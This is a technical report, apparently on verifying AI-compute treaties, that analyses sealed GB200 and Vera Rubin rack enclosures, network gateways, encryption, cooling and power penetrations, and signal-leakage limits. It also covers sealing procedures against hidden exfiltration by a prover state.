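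To tap a training rack's fibres without recording everything on them, Cankaya proposes putting splitters on every link and connecting them to an optical switch, which sends one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder. The verifier can later check a captured fragment against the training run that the prover declared. Equipment for 256 links would cost about $25,000, adding about 0.6% to the price of a $4 million rack, and would have room for all 72 cluster ports in both directions. That estimate assumes one fibre per link in each direction, but some 400-gigabit links spread their data over several.

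Random sampling is much better at finding continuous activity than a single theft. Suppose the recorder watches one of the 144 one-way streams at a time, chosen at random every second. If a prover used one stream continuously for a forbidden job, the recorder would have a 99% chance of sampling it within about 11 minutes. It would have only about a 9% chance of sampling a 13-second transfer of the V3 model. Links that can reach the outside world therefore need complete recording, while sampling is suitable for traffic between racks behind a recorded boundary.

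Storage traffic falls between these cases. It shows which models and datasets the GPUs load and when a training run saves its progress, so it is more informative than most cluster traffic. It also comes in bursts, and Cankaya cites a DeepSeek system that peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second but averages about three. Recorders shared between racks could hash all of it for about 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost.

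### Gateways at the wall

A splitter copies what the prover sends but can't remove a hidden message from it. The prover could hide one by varying the timing of packets, using a colour of light that the receiver doesn't detect, or choosing the supposedly random numbers in packet headers to encode it. A gateway blocks many of these methods by receiving each packet and sending out a new one.

At its simplest, a gateway converts light to an electrical signal and back again, so that no light from the prover's equipment leaves the enclosure. MIRI expects this to take only a handful of transceivers (the modules that convert between light and electricity) for an inference pod, and hundreds per pod for large training runs, at a single-digit percentage of the cost of the servers. At Cankaya's price of $450 each, the transceivers for all 144 fast links in one rack, two per link with one facing each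 way, would cost about $130,000, or 3.2% of a $4 million rack. The transceivers for two uplinks would cost only $1,800.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a more capable device that also cleans the packet headers, evens out the timing and hashes the contents. The header fields need random values for the network's security, so the device can't set them to zero. If the prover chose the random numbers, it could hide data in them, and if the verifier did, it could use them to signal to its own hidden equipment. The two sides therefore run a coin-flip protocol. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them.

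The prover doesn't have to trust the verifier's hashing chip either. A splitter on the outgoing line gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can compute the same hashes from its own data and check that the stream contains nothing else. The two sides therefore don't need a processor they both trust, which would be very difficult to provide between rival states. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

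Their design normally sits near the edge of the data centre, though they allow for gateways lower down, perhaps one per pod. Monitoring at the edge is far cheaper than monitoring every rack. Cankaya estimates about $885,000 in materials for a site with 200,000 GPUs, even with 100 times the expected traffic, while a $10,000 device on each rack would cost about $28 million for the same number of GPUs. But that is about 0.25% of the price of the racks, and rack gateways let the verifier attribute traffic to a particular rack of 72 GPUs, so they seem worth their price as a second layer.

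If a rack's only gateway fails, the operator loses about $37,000 a day in revenue, assuming each GPU generates 3,000 tokens per second and tokens sell for $2 per million. The operator will therefore want a spare gateway already connected, and the verifier has to make sure that switching to it doesn't open an unrecorded path.

Some data could still be hidden in the traffic through the gateway. Customers' prompts are free-form text, so a coded instruction for a secret job could pass through undetected. Outgoing data might include temperature readings or fan speeds that nobody can recompute later, and the parties would need rules limiting how much of this can leave. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could still get out through a well-designed gateway. At that rate, copying V3 would take about 1,700 years, although the short results of a secret job could leave much sooner.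 Cankaya wants tests on real traffic before anyone relies on this number.

### Trusted network cards

A verifier could also put the checking inside the rack's existing network cards. Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a component on the data path that can inspect or block what passes, and they consider the network card a promising place for one. An interlock there can treat the GPU as a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to new chips. Amazon's Nitro cards already do something similar to isolate cloud customers from one another.

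On a GB200, the verifier would have to trust or replace 108 network cards, 72 for the cluster and 36 for storage and management. Large cloud companies have their own network protocols and custom cards, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace. The cards would also be in the prover's machine, so the rack's seal would have to protect them from physical alteration.

NVLink traffic doesn't pass through a network card, so a card on its own could verify what one GPU sends to another rack, but not what 72 GPUs do together. The enclosure complements the cards by keeping NVLink traffic inside the rack, while the cards control the permitted links out of it.

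The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, may make this easier because NVIDIA connects its BlueField-4 processor directly to the cluster network cards, so that one component can manage them. The feature is meant for cloud companies, but in a verification agreement the cloud company may be the prover. The verifier would then need its own control over the processor's software for the feature to help. A separate gateway outside the server is easier to inspect and looks like the better choice for the first deployments.

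### What encryption costs and who holds the keys

If the verifier can't keep someone away from a cable, it can try to make the data on it useless. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing cost of this for an H100 GPU with a common method called AES-GCM, which both hides data and reveals changes to it. They assume about 75 operations per byte. The share of the chip's capacity is then

share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second.

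An H100 GPU performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, and encrypting that traffic would take about 3% of the GPU's computing capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11%.

The paper also gives about 0.5% for PCIe, which connects the GPU to the CPU and the wider network. The printed formula again uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11%. The 128 gigabytes per second stated elsewhere in the paper gives 0.48%, so the result is right and the formula contains a slip. By the same method, a 400-gigabit cluster port would need about 0.4%, counting both directions. Encrypting only what leaves the rack therefore needs roughly a ninth of what encrypting NVLink needs.

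Dedicated circuits can remove most of even this cost. The slow part of AES-GCM doesn't depend on the data, so a chip can prepare it in advance and combine it with the data as they arrive. Blackwell GPUs have such circuits for NVLink and run them at close to full speed, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

How encryption helps the verifier depends on who controls the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose placing a trusted processor beside each GPU to hold them. The operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each processor then looks up the approved recipients' public keys, generates a secret key for its own outgoing data, and sends that secret key to the recipients in encrypted form. An undeclared machine on the same cable would receive only data it couldn't decrypt. This could limit a training run to a fixed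 set of GPUs without anyone recording the run.

AI systems often send the same data to many chips, so each sender uses the same key for all its recipients. This is one weakness, because an attacker who compromised one recipient could read everything sent with that key and perhaps forge messages too. Switches that do arithmetic on data passing through them would also need trusted processors, since they would have to decrypt the numbers to add them.

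If the prover holds the keys, encryption protects the traffic from outsiders but also hides it from the verifier's taps. To allow checking, the prover can store the keys and hand them to a protected checking facility after the session ends. The problem is serious when the keys exist only inside protected hardware that the operator can't read, because the prover may then be unable to reveal them. In that case, the parties would have to leave the tapped links unencrypted, put the gateway at a point where the data are unencrypted, or trust checking software inside the protected hardware.

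### Confidential computing across a whole rack

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing is protected hardware of this kind. It runs a customer's work in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processors that is meant to be closed to the machine's operator. The customer uses attestation to check the hardware and software before sending any secrets. This overlaps with the purpose of a tamper boundary, so it might seem to make a sealed rack unnecessary.

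NVIDIA's protection of NVLink has changed between generations. On eight-GPU systems from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. An answer in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted data. It adds that suitable analysis equipment is probably hard to get, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the changes might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These difficulties would hinder a thief, but they would be much smaller for a government with its own electronics laboratories.

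Blackwell brought back NVLink encryption, but the mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe covers at most eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine. They list Intel and AMD CPUs as compatible, while the GB200 uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPU. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack can share one encrypted domain.

The slowdown from Confidential Computing seems acceptable. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Turning on Confidential Computing reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The average loss was a little under 4%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings reached that level.

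Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to the rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform can also encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. Checking dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches together as one trusted system (attestation) is a new problem, and an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026) presents it as a challenge in its own right.

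This weakens one argument for sealing the rack. If NVLink is encrypted and only attested chips can get the keys, someone who reaches the copper spine can't read the traffic or easily add an undeclared GPU. The verifier could then consider sealing the trays and leaving the cables between them exposed.

Confidential Computing doesn't remove the need for physical protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that on Hopper and Blackwell it should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as devices that listen on the connections to a processor, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. NVIDIA's page on the Rubin version makes no broader claim about physical tampering. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access defeated some confidential-computing guarantees on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD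 and Intel.

A sealed rack addresses this weakness, since an attacker would have to get through the wall before touching the hardware. If someone does get in, encryption may keep them from reading much during a short visit. After a confirmed breach, the verifier should still treat the keys inside as possibly stolen.

Confidential Computing is also designed to protect a model's owner from whoever runs the building, rather than to inform a verifier. In a treaty, the owner and the operator may be the same company, or two companies under the same government. NVIDIA's "confidential bare metal" option lets the model's owner operate and verify the protected environment itself. A rival state would learn from attestation which software had started, but it couldn't see what the software did next unless both sides had agreed on that software in advance.

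The verifier would also have to trust NVIDIA. Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept one vendor's chips and attestation as the basis of an agreement. Independent checking is difficult too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, and its authors reported security findings to the company.

For a GB200, the rack's wall is still the main protection for NVLink traffic, and a gateway on one or two uplinks is the most practical way to monitor an inference rack. On Vera Rubin, a domestic regulator that already trusts NVIDIA could reasonably use tray seals instead of the larger enclosure. A treaty verifier has less reason to switch, because it would be replacing a metal wall that its own inspectors can examine with encryption that they mostly can't. However, even a good metal wall has to let in power and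 coolant, which can also carry signals.

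## Getting coolant, air and power through a sealed wall

A verifier can't seal a GB200 rack completely, because all the electricity it draws becomes heat that has to be removed. NVIDIA says the rack draws about 120 kilowatts. The cabinet's 9.4 square metres of metal would shed only about 3 kilowatts if they were 30°C warmer than the room. The cabinet, compute trays and switch trays of a GB300 rack weigh about 860 kilograms in total, based on Lenovo's listed weights. If the heat couldn't escape, 120 kilowatts would warm that much metal by roughly 18°C every minute.

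The wall therefore needs openings for coolant, power and usually air. Each opening could also let in a tool or carry a signal, so its design has to balance security against the rack's need for cooling and power.

### The coolant's route

Liquid coolant carries away most of the heat. A coolant distribution unit, with pumps and a heat exchanger, sits in the rack or in the same row. It pumps coolant through a hose with a one-inch connector to a vertical manifold at the back of the rack. Each tray draws coolant from the manifold through a quick disconnect, a coupling that closes itself when a technician pulls the tray out.

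Inside the tray, the coolant flows through channels in cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit on the chips. It then passes through a second coupling into the return manifold and back to the distribution unit. The 27 compute and switch trays need at least 54 couplings in total, but only two pipes have to cross the rack's wall.

The required flow depends on how much the coolant is allowed to warm up:

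flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise).

Water's specific heat is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Removing 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C therefore takes 100 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or about 2.4 kilograms per second (143 litres a minute).

Real racks are close to this. QCT (2025), a server maker, says a GB200 rack needs 115 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 17 kilowatts of air cooling, with a coolant flow of up to 130 litres a minute. At that flow, the liquid would warm by about 13°C. The total of 132 kilowatts is higher than NVIDIA's figure, presumably because QCT is giving a design limit.

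Warmer coolant needs a much higher flow rate. For a GB300 rack, Lenovo specifies 59 litres a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C and 177 if it arrives at 45°C, the highest temperature allowed. The pressure lost in the rack rises eightfold, from 2.3 to 18.4 pounds per square inch. Any filter or barrier that the verifier puts in the pipe will therefore cause a larger pressure loss at a site that saves energy by running its coolant warm.

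### Bringing the pipes through

Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to get liquid through a secure enclosure. In the simpler one, the pipes cross the wall, possibly through a protective layer that lets liquid pass. They don't specify the layer, but it would presumably be a rigid porous barrier that stops anyone from pushing a tool or cable through the pipe.

Such a porous barrier would need a wide section of pipe. At 130 litres a minute, coolant moves through a one-inch bore at about 4 metres per second, and at that speed the barrier would cause a large pressure drop. In a section 10 centimetres across, the coolant would slow to about 0.3 metres per second. The barrier would also catch debris, so the operator would need a way to clean it under supervision.

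The other option is a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger at the wall, so no liquid crosses the boundary. An ordinary coolant distribution unit works this way, so the verifier could get most of the benefit by moving the unit inside the wall. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) describes one that can remove 250 kilowatts, about twice what a GB200 rack needs, and has two pumps that technicians can swap while it runs.

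In a heat exchanger, the inner coolant is always somewhat warmer than the water that cools it. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the difference as 4°C for a unit that serves eight racks. Moving an existing unit inside the wall would not increase this difference, but adding a second exchanger would add about another 4°C. If that raised a GB300 rack's supply temperature from 40°C to 44°C, the required flow would rise from 119 litres a minute to about 160.

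The larger drawback is maintenance. Pumps wear out and coolant needs topping up, and with a closed loop both jobs have to be done inside the seal. This is easier to accept for a group of eight racks, which can share one large unit with a spare pump, than for 1,389 single racks with a unit each.

The closed loop is more secure than a direct pipe. It contains a fixed amount of liquid, so level and pressure sensors like those in QCT's separate cooling cabinet would show if someone drained or opened the loop. But the heat exchanger's metal plates can still conduct sound and electricity.

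MIRI suggests breaking the path completely by letting the water fall through air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. The gap interrupts sound and electrical signals in the water, and an inspector can see that nobody has run a cable through the pipe. Both the supply and the return would need a gap like this.

Falling water loses pressure, so the enclosure would need another pump. Restoring 30 pounds per square inch at 130 litres a minute takes only about 0.45 kilowatts before pump losses. Dirt and air bubbles are a bigger worry because the coolant channels are narrow. The gaps should therefore go on the building-water side of a heat exchanger inside the wall, where the water never reaches the cold plates.

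For domestic regulation, plain pipes with fixed, inspectable fittings are probably enough. A closed loop makes more sense under a treaty, and the falling-water tank is worth adding only if tests show that other measures don't suppress signals in the pipes well enough. In either case, the Lenovo manifold that connects at the top of the rack would be better, since inspectors can see overhead pipes more easily than pipes under a raised floor.

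### Letting air in without leaving a hole

Air carries a small share of the heat but needs by far the largest openings. That share is 13% for the GB200, according to QCT's figures. For the GB300, Lenovo's product guide gives about 10%, but Lenovo's interactive model of the rack shows 18 kilowatts removed by air and 118 by liquid, or 13% by air. The air cools parts such as storage drives, power supplies and the modules that plug into the network ports.

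A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per degree. If the air warms by 15°C, removing 17 kilowatts takes 0.94 cubic metres of air per second. At a moderate speed of 2 metres per second, the inlet would need an area of 0.47 square metres, which is more than a third of the cabinet's front and about 900 times the area of the coolant inlet. The outlet would need to be about as large.

MIRI proposes running the air through ducts with at least two right-angle bends and covering the openings with honeycomb mesh. The bends block any straight path into the cabinet, and each one weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 decibels, where every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power. The honeycomb is made of narrow metal tubes set side by side. Air flows through them, but radio waves with wavelengths much longer than a tube's width die out inside.

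Bent ducts reduce cooling only slightly. When air moves at 2 metres per second, a sharp bend lowers its pressure by only two or three pascals, a small load for server fans. However, a single duct of the required size could add as much as 0.8 metres to the front and the same to the back. Many narrow bent channels side by side, like the slats of a louvred door, would be much shallower. Inspectors can check the sheet metal with a lamp and a small camera, though they would also have to look for anything threaded through the mesh.

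Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam instead, which could serve as both a barrier and a tamper sensor. Its pores leave no direct line of sight, and radio sensors could measure the foam's particular shape, so drilling through it would change the reading.

The foam resists airflow through its whole thickness, and it would clog with dust. Cleaning or replacing it would disturb the surface that the sensors are supposed to protect, which would then have to be measured again with both parties present. The evidence for radio sensing is also limited. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype, which measures the radio response inside an enclosure, have only used metal probes, so they don't show whether it would detect plastic or glass. Bent ducts with honeycomb are the better choice for now.

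A third possibility is to keep the air inside and cool it there. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, describes heat-exchanger doors from Supermicro that attach to the back of a rack and transfer heat from its exhaust air to liquid. They can remove 50 or 80 kilowatts, more than the 17 needed here. If the enclosure guided the cooled air back to the front, it would need no air openings. Removing the 17 kilowatts this way would take about 24 extra litres of water a minute if the water warmed by 10°C.

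Cooling the air inside the seal requires fairly cool water. Lenovo allows air of up to 35°C at the GB300's trays, while the coolant for the chips can be as warm as 45°C. A site that runs its coolant at 45°C would therefore need a separate, colder water supply to cool the air. The fans and the door would also be inside the seal, so repairing them could mean breaking it. For a treaty, avoiding a half-square-metre hole could still justify the extra equipment and maintenance.

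NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, needs less air. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the Rubin servers as entirely liquid-cooled, with "no fans anywhere in the system" and sealed front panels instead of the perforated ones on older servers. That appears to be true of the trays, which GIGABYTE also lists as 100% liquid-cooled, but some complete racks still need air. Flex's datasheet *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) specifies fans and front-to-back airflow for one of the rack's power shelves.

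The fans remove the heat released when the power supplies convert alternating current to direct current. Lenovo gives efficiencies of 96.5% and 97.5% for its GB300 power supplies. If the Vera Rubin supplies are similar, those in a rack drawing 240 kilowatts would release 6 to 8.4 kilowatts of heat into the air. The rack could then run with about half the GB200's airflow or less. It could run without air openings if the enclosure had a small heat exchanger or the power shelves stood outside the wall.

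### Where the wall should meet the power supply

At 50 volts, 120 kilowatts requires a current of 2,400 amperes. Yet in its slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, NVIDIA rates the GB200 rack's bus bar at only 1,400 amperes. That is probably enough because the power shelves sit at both the top and the bottom of the rack. If each end supplies half the current, no part of the bar carries more than about 1,200 amperes.

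The wall could either enclose the power shelves, so that alternating-current cables pass through it, or run between the shelves and the trays, so that the bus bar passes through it.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rack power | About 120 kilowatts | Up to 240 kilowatts |
| Power shelves | Eight of 33 kilowatts | Four of 110 kilowatts |
| Alternating-current cables | Eight | Eight, two per shelf |
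| Maximum current the cables are rated for | 60 amperes | 96 amperes |
| Total direct current at full load | 2,400 amperes at 50 volts | About 4,600 amperes at 52 volts |
| Bus bar rating | 1,400 amperes | 5,000 amperes |

The GB200's cable rating comes from Lenovo's guide to the GB300, which uses power shelves of the same size. The Vera Rubin figures come from GIGABYTE and Flex.

The alternating-current cables are much easier to filter than the direct-current ones. When eight shelves share a 120-kilowatt load at 415 volts, each alternating-current conductor carries about 21 amperes. Heat loss rises with the square of the current, so the same resistance would lose more than 3,000 times as much power in a direct-current conductor carrying 1,200 amperes. A filter with a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm would lose 144 watts in each direct-current conductor.

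If power crosses the wall at the bus bar, the power supplies and their fans stay outside. The sealed space then needs less air, and a technician can replace a failed supply without opening the boundary. The power shelves' controllers also stay outside the trusted space. Flex's controller has its own processor, eight gigabytes of storage and a network port, so inside the boundary it would be one more computer to inspect.

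But a thick, exposed conductor is hard to seal around, and on Vera Rubin it is also liquid-cooled, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*. For both racks, it makes more sense to put the outer wall around the power shelves and filter the incoming cables. A metal partition could then separate the shelves from the trays, with a door for each compartment, so that someone replacing a power supply couldn't reach a GPU.

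This balance may change when racks receive direct current at 800 volts, as Electronic Design expects NVIDIA's Kyber generation to do. At that voltage, 240 kilowatts requires only 300 amperes, so direct-current cables could cross the wall through filters of a manageable size.

The filters are low-pass, which means they let slow changes in current through and block fast ones. They have to pass the supply's 50 or 60 hertz, and MIRI expects them to pass frequencies at least ten times higher too, since a tighter filter would waste too much power. Commercial filters built to intelligence-agency standards typically pass frequencies up to several kilohertz. Manufacturers mostly make such filters by hand to order, so MIRI can't say what they would cost in bulk.

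Energy storage in the power supplies smooths out some of the variations in current that the filters let through. Each of Flex's 18.4-kilowatt supplies can store more than 1,200 joules, enough to run at full power for about 65 milliseconds. This storage is meant to protect the electricity supply from sudden changes in the GPUs' load, but it also hides fast variations from anyone measuring the current outside. Slower variations would still be visible.

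Each power cable includes a safety earth wire connected to the equipment, and nobody can safely remove it. MIRI calls it trivial to stop signals from passing between a rack's frame and the enclosure by breaking the electrical contact between them, but the earth wire would still be connected to the equipment. The filter assembly should connect that wire to the enclosure at the point where the wire enters.

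### Setting a limit on leakage

Even well-made openings will let some signal through as radio, sound or small electrical changes. MIRI's limit of a few kilobits per second allows for this. The calculation starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any device can send data through a noisy channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* the available frequency range in hertz, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. The limit holds however clever the sender is. A verifier can measure how much a wall weakens a signal and how much noise is present, even though it can't know what equipment a state has developed.

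There are three ways to reduce *C*. Filters narrow the range of frequencies, walls and bends weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. To limit a channel's capacity in bits per second to 1% of its bandwidth in hertz, the signal has to be about 22 decibels weaker than the noise. For a radio channel one gigahertz wide, it has to be 62 decibels weaker to limit capacity to one kilobit per second. A limit of five kilobits per second requires a difference of about 55 decibels, with noise nearly 300,000 times as strong as the signal.

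Most of the shielding work is at the doors, seams and openings, because the metal is rarely the weak point. At 800 megahertz, mild steel weakens a radio wave by about 9 decibels every 7 micrometres, so a one-millimetre sheet effectively stops it. Very low-frequency magnetic fields do get through, but such low frequencies can carry only a little data.

Pipes need to be grounded through a good electrical connection to the enclosure. Otherwise, a metal pipe can pick up a signal on one side of the wall and carry it to the other. MIRI would ground both the pipe and the liquid inside it, preferably at separate points. Even very pure water needs grounding because it can still carry a small voltage. To stop vibrations, MIRI would leave air gaps between racks and put isolating mounts underneath them.

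Added noise has to be unpredictable to the prover, or the prover could subtract it. The verifier knows what the jammer is sending, so it can subtract the noise and listen for signals hidden underneath. MIRI cites ordinary radios that removed 39 decibels of their own noise this way, leaving about one part in 8,000. The jammer can also stop at random moments while a sensor takes readings. This works particularly well for sound, which travels too slowly for a sender to react to the pause in time.

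A prover therefore risks detection by transmitting strongly enough to overcome the noise, but gets very little data out by transmitting weakly. Inspections add to the risk, because a powerful transmitter or sensitive receiver found in a server is hard to explain.

MIRI's formula may overstate the combined effect of walls and jammers, though. It reduces the signal by the wall's attenuation but leaves the noise at full strength. That is correct for incoming signals if the jammer is inside the enclosure, as in MIRI's design. But the wall weakens both an outgoing signal and the jammer's noise, so the verifier would have to rely on the noise already present outside or put another jammer there.

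Adding noise to the power cables can greatly reduce how much data they leak. A filter that leaves a 10-kilohertz gap lets through 10 kilobits of data per second when signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67 kilobits when the signal is 100 times stronger. A GB200 rack has eight power cables, so together they could leak between 80 and 533 kilobits per second, far above the target. MIRI estimates that adding noise and listening through it could cut the leak to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, which requires noise about 25 decibels above the signal, all eight would leak 400 bits per second.

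The 70-billion-parameter model in MIRI's example takes up 560 billion bits at one byte per parameter. At five kilobits per second, copying it would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. Ordinary training across the boundary would also be far too slow. The limit does not protect small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key could be sent out in a twentieth of a second.

The three-and-a-half-year figure also assumes that only one enclosure is leaking. In a hall with 1,389 separately sealed racks, each rack could send a different part of the same model. At five kilobits per second per rack, the whole model would leak in about 22 hours. If the racks were instead sealed in 174 groups of eight, with each group leaking at that rate, it would take about a week.

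A prover would need hidden equipment in each of those enclosures, which makes discovery much more likely unless inspectors can't recognise the design. If the hall's limit of five kilobits per second were enforced only at the racks, each rack would have to leak less than four bits per second. It is more realistic to allow each rack a few kilobits per second and enforce the stricter total at the building's wall, where there are fewer openings to filter and guards can watch them.

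## Building, moving and installing a sealed rack

Someone has to build the enclosure, move it into the hall and close it around a rack that weighs more than a tonne. Deciding when to apply the seal is harder than the steelwork, because a seal can't reveal anything that happened to the hardware beforehand. Recent smuggling cases suggest that a lot can happen between the factory and an inspection.

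### Weight and floor load

Lenovo lists a GB300 compute tray at 29 kilograms and a switch tray at 17, so the 18 compute trays weigh 522 kilograms and the nine switch trays 153. Adding the empty cabinet gives the 860 kilograms mentioned earlier, which excludes the power shelves, copper spine, manifolds, bus bar and coolant. In May 2025, Fortune quoted Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as saying that a Grace Blackwell system is "nearly two tons". For planning, 1.4 tonnes is a reasonable figure between the two, though an installer should weigh the actual rack.

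The cabinet weighs 1.4 tonnes and covers 0.72 square metres of floor, so its average load is about 1.9 tonnes per square metre. The load is much more concentrated under its feet, each of which would carry 350 kilograms if four feet shared the weight equally.

Steel sheet weighs 7.85 kilograms per square metre for each millimetre of thickness. Panels fixed directly to the rack would cover about 9.4 square metres. A separate cabinet on its own base, with ten centimetres of clearance on every side, would need about 12.8.

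| Enclosure | Added steel | Total weight | Average floor load per square metre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1,400 kg | 1.9 tonnes |
| 1 mm panels fixed to the rack | 75 kg | 1,475 kg | 2.0 tonnes |
| 3 mm panels fixed to the rack | 220 kg | 1,620 kg | 2.3 tonnes |
| 2 mm separate cabinet | 200 kg | 1,600 kg | 1.4 tonnes |
| 6 mm separate cabinet | 600 kg | 2,000 kg | 1.8 tonnes |

Frames, hinges, door seals and honeycomb might add another 50% to the weight of the panels. Even with these included, one-millimetre panels would make the rack only about 8% heavier. One millimetre of steel is enough to stop radio waves, so the main reason to use thicker steel is to slow down someone with a cutting tool.

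A separate cabinet spreads the load better if its base is stiff enough, but it would take up an extra 0.4 square metres of floor per rack, or about 560 square metres across 1,389 racks. The cabinet would also be 2.4 metres high, which is too tall for many doorways, so it makes more sense to ship it as flat panels and bolt them together in the hall.

Flat panels are also easier for two parties who distrust each other to check. The supplier, whether verifier or prover, could provide extra panels for the other party to cut up and search for hidden devices. If 5% of the panels hid something that cutting would always reveal, cutting up 59 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A site with six panels on each of 1,389 racks would need more than 8,300, so the waste would be under 1%.

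### What existing secure cabinets can do

Governments and companies already run equipment in places they don't fully control. The US General Services Administration approves steel security containers for information processing systems, which are safes that can hold network equipment while it runs. Its Class 5 rating requires a container to withstand 10 person-minutes of forced entry, 30 person-minutes of covert entry and 20 person-hours of surreptitious entry. Covert entry leaves traces that an ordinary user would miss but a trained inspector can find, while surreptitious entry leaves no traces that even the inspector can find.

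Twenty hours of delay is useful if guards pass every hour, but a prover who owns the building and has months to work must also be watched. Cooling is also a problem, because a closed steel box could shed only about 3 of the rack's 120 kilowatts of heat.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is in a position closer to the verifier's when it installs Outposts racks in customers' buildings, because Amazon owns and maintains the machines but the customer controls the room. The rack encrypts its stored data, and decrypting it requires a small removable device called the Nitro Security Key. Destroying the device makes the data permanently unreadable.

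A sealed AI rack could use the same idea to protect the prover. Before a rack left the building for inspection or repair, the prover could remove the key and be confident that its models weren't leaving too. The key protects only data, so someone who stole the rack could still load new software and use the GPUs. First-generation Outposts racks draw at most 15 kilovolt-amperes, so their heat load is about an eighth of an NVL72's.

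Radio-shielded cabinets are designed to prevent eavesdropping rather than break-ins. With air cooling alone, even a cabinet with honeycomb across its entire front could remove only about 48 kilowatts of heat at the air speed and temperature rise assumed earlier, which is 40% of what a GB200 rack needs. The GB300 is harder to cool, since Lenovo gives a normal load of 135 kilowatts and peaks of up to 155.

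None of these cabinets could hold an NVL72 without modification. But because the NVL72 is liquid-cooled, air has to remove only about 17 kilowatts of its heat, slightly more than an Outposts rack produces in total. A manufacturer could therefore start with an air-cooled secure cabinet and add fixed coolant pipes. Securing the pipes and air ducts would probably take more design work than the cabinet itself.

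### Sealing at the factory, at a joint facility or on site

Lenovo installs the trays, power shelves and management switches at the factory and tests its liquid-cooled systems again as complete racks, so that customers can put them straight into service. A verifier could station inspectors at the end of the production line to seal each rack. This would leave the least time for tampering, and one team could cover many customers. A precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

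A factory seal has to survive the journey and the installation. In the data hall, technicians have to connect the coolant, power and network cables, check for leaks, and run the rack under load. They could make the connections from outside if the enclosure had couplings in its wall, but they couldn't fix a tray that had come loose in transit without breaking the seal. If each of the 27 trays had a 1% chance of needing attention on arrival, about 24% of the racks would have to be opened, or about 330 at a site with 1,389 racks.

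According to Lenovo's parts list, some customers' racks may arrive without the cable cartridges that form the copper spine. Someone would then have to install the spine after delivery, inside the space the seal is meant to protect.

A joint facility would let both sides examine the hardware away from either side's territory or staff. Harack and colleagues already want the parties to create a data centre that both have verified, where they can check sensitive AI work without revealing its contents. A sealing facility could share that data centre's guards and test equipment. A joint facility is the best place for slow work such as taking trays apart, comparing boards with reference samples and looking for added parts.

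Sending every rack there would be expensive. On the earlier assumptions, an inference rack earns about $37,000 a day, so a two-week detour would lose the operator about $520,000 in revenue. That is 13% of the price of a $4 million rack, above the 10% that Cankaya considers the most a retrofit should cost. The loss would be smaller if the operator was still waiting for power or a finished building, but the delay could easily cost more than the enclosure.

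Examining a random sample would cost much less. If 1% of a site's 25,000 compute trays had been altered and the facility could always recognise the alteration, examining about 300 trays would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tray. Those 300 trays would fill about 17 racks. The prover would have to commit to a complete list of serial numbers before the sample was chosen, and shouldn't be able to swap trays between the choice and the examination.

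Sealing on site, after the trays are in place and working, avoids both the faults found on arrival and the long detour. It is also the only option for the racks that are already running. Its weakness is that the hardware has already spent time in the prover's hands. For racks that are still to be built, a temporary seal on each crate can cover the journey, and the permanent one can follow in this order:

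1. Inspectors check the transport seals and compare every tray with the factory's list. A rack with a broken seal goes to a full examination.

2. Technicians connect the coolant, power and network cables while both parties watch.

3. The operator runs the rack at full load for long enough to reveal leaks and loose connections. During the test, each GPU signs a fresh random challenge, which shows that it is present and working.

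4. Inspectors search the space between the rack and the panels, photograph the cabling, and record any unused ports.

5. Both parties close the enclosure, apply their own seals and keep copies of the records.

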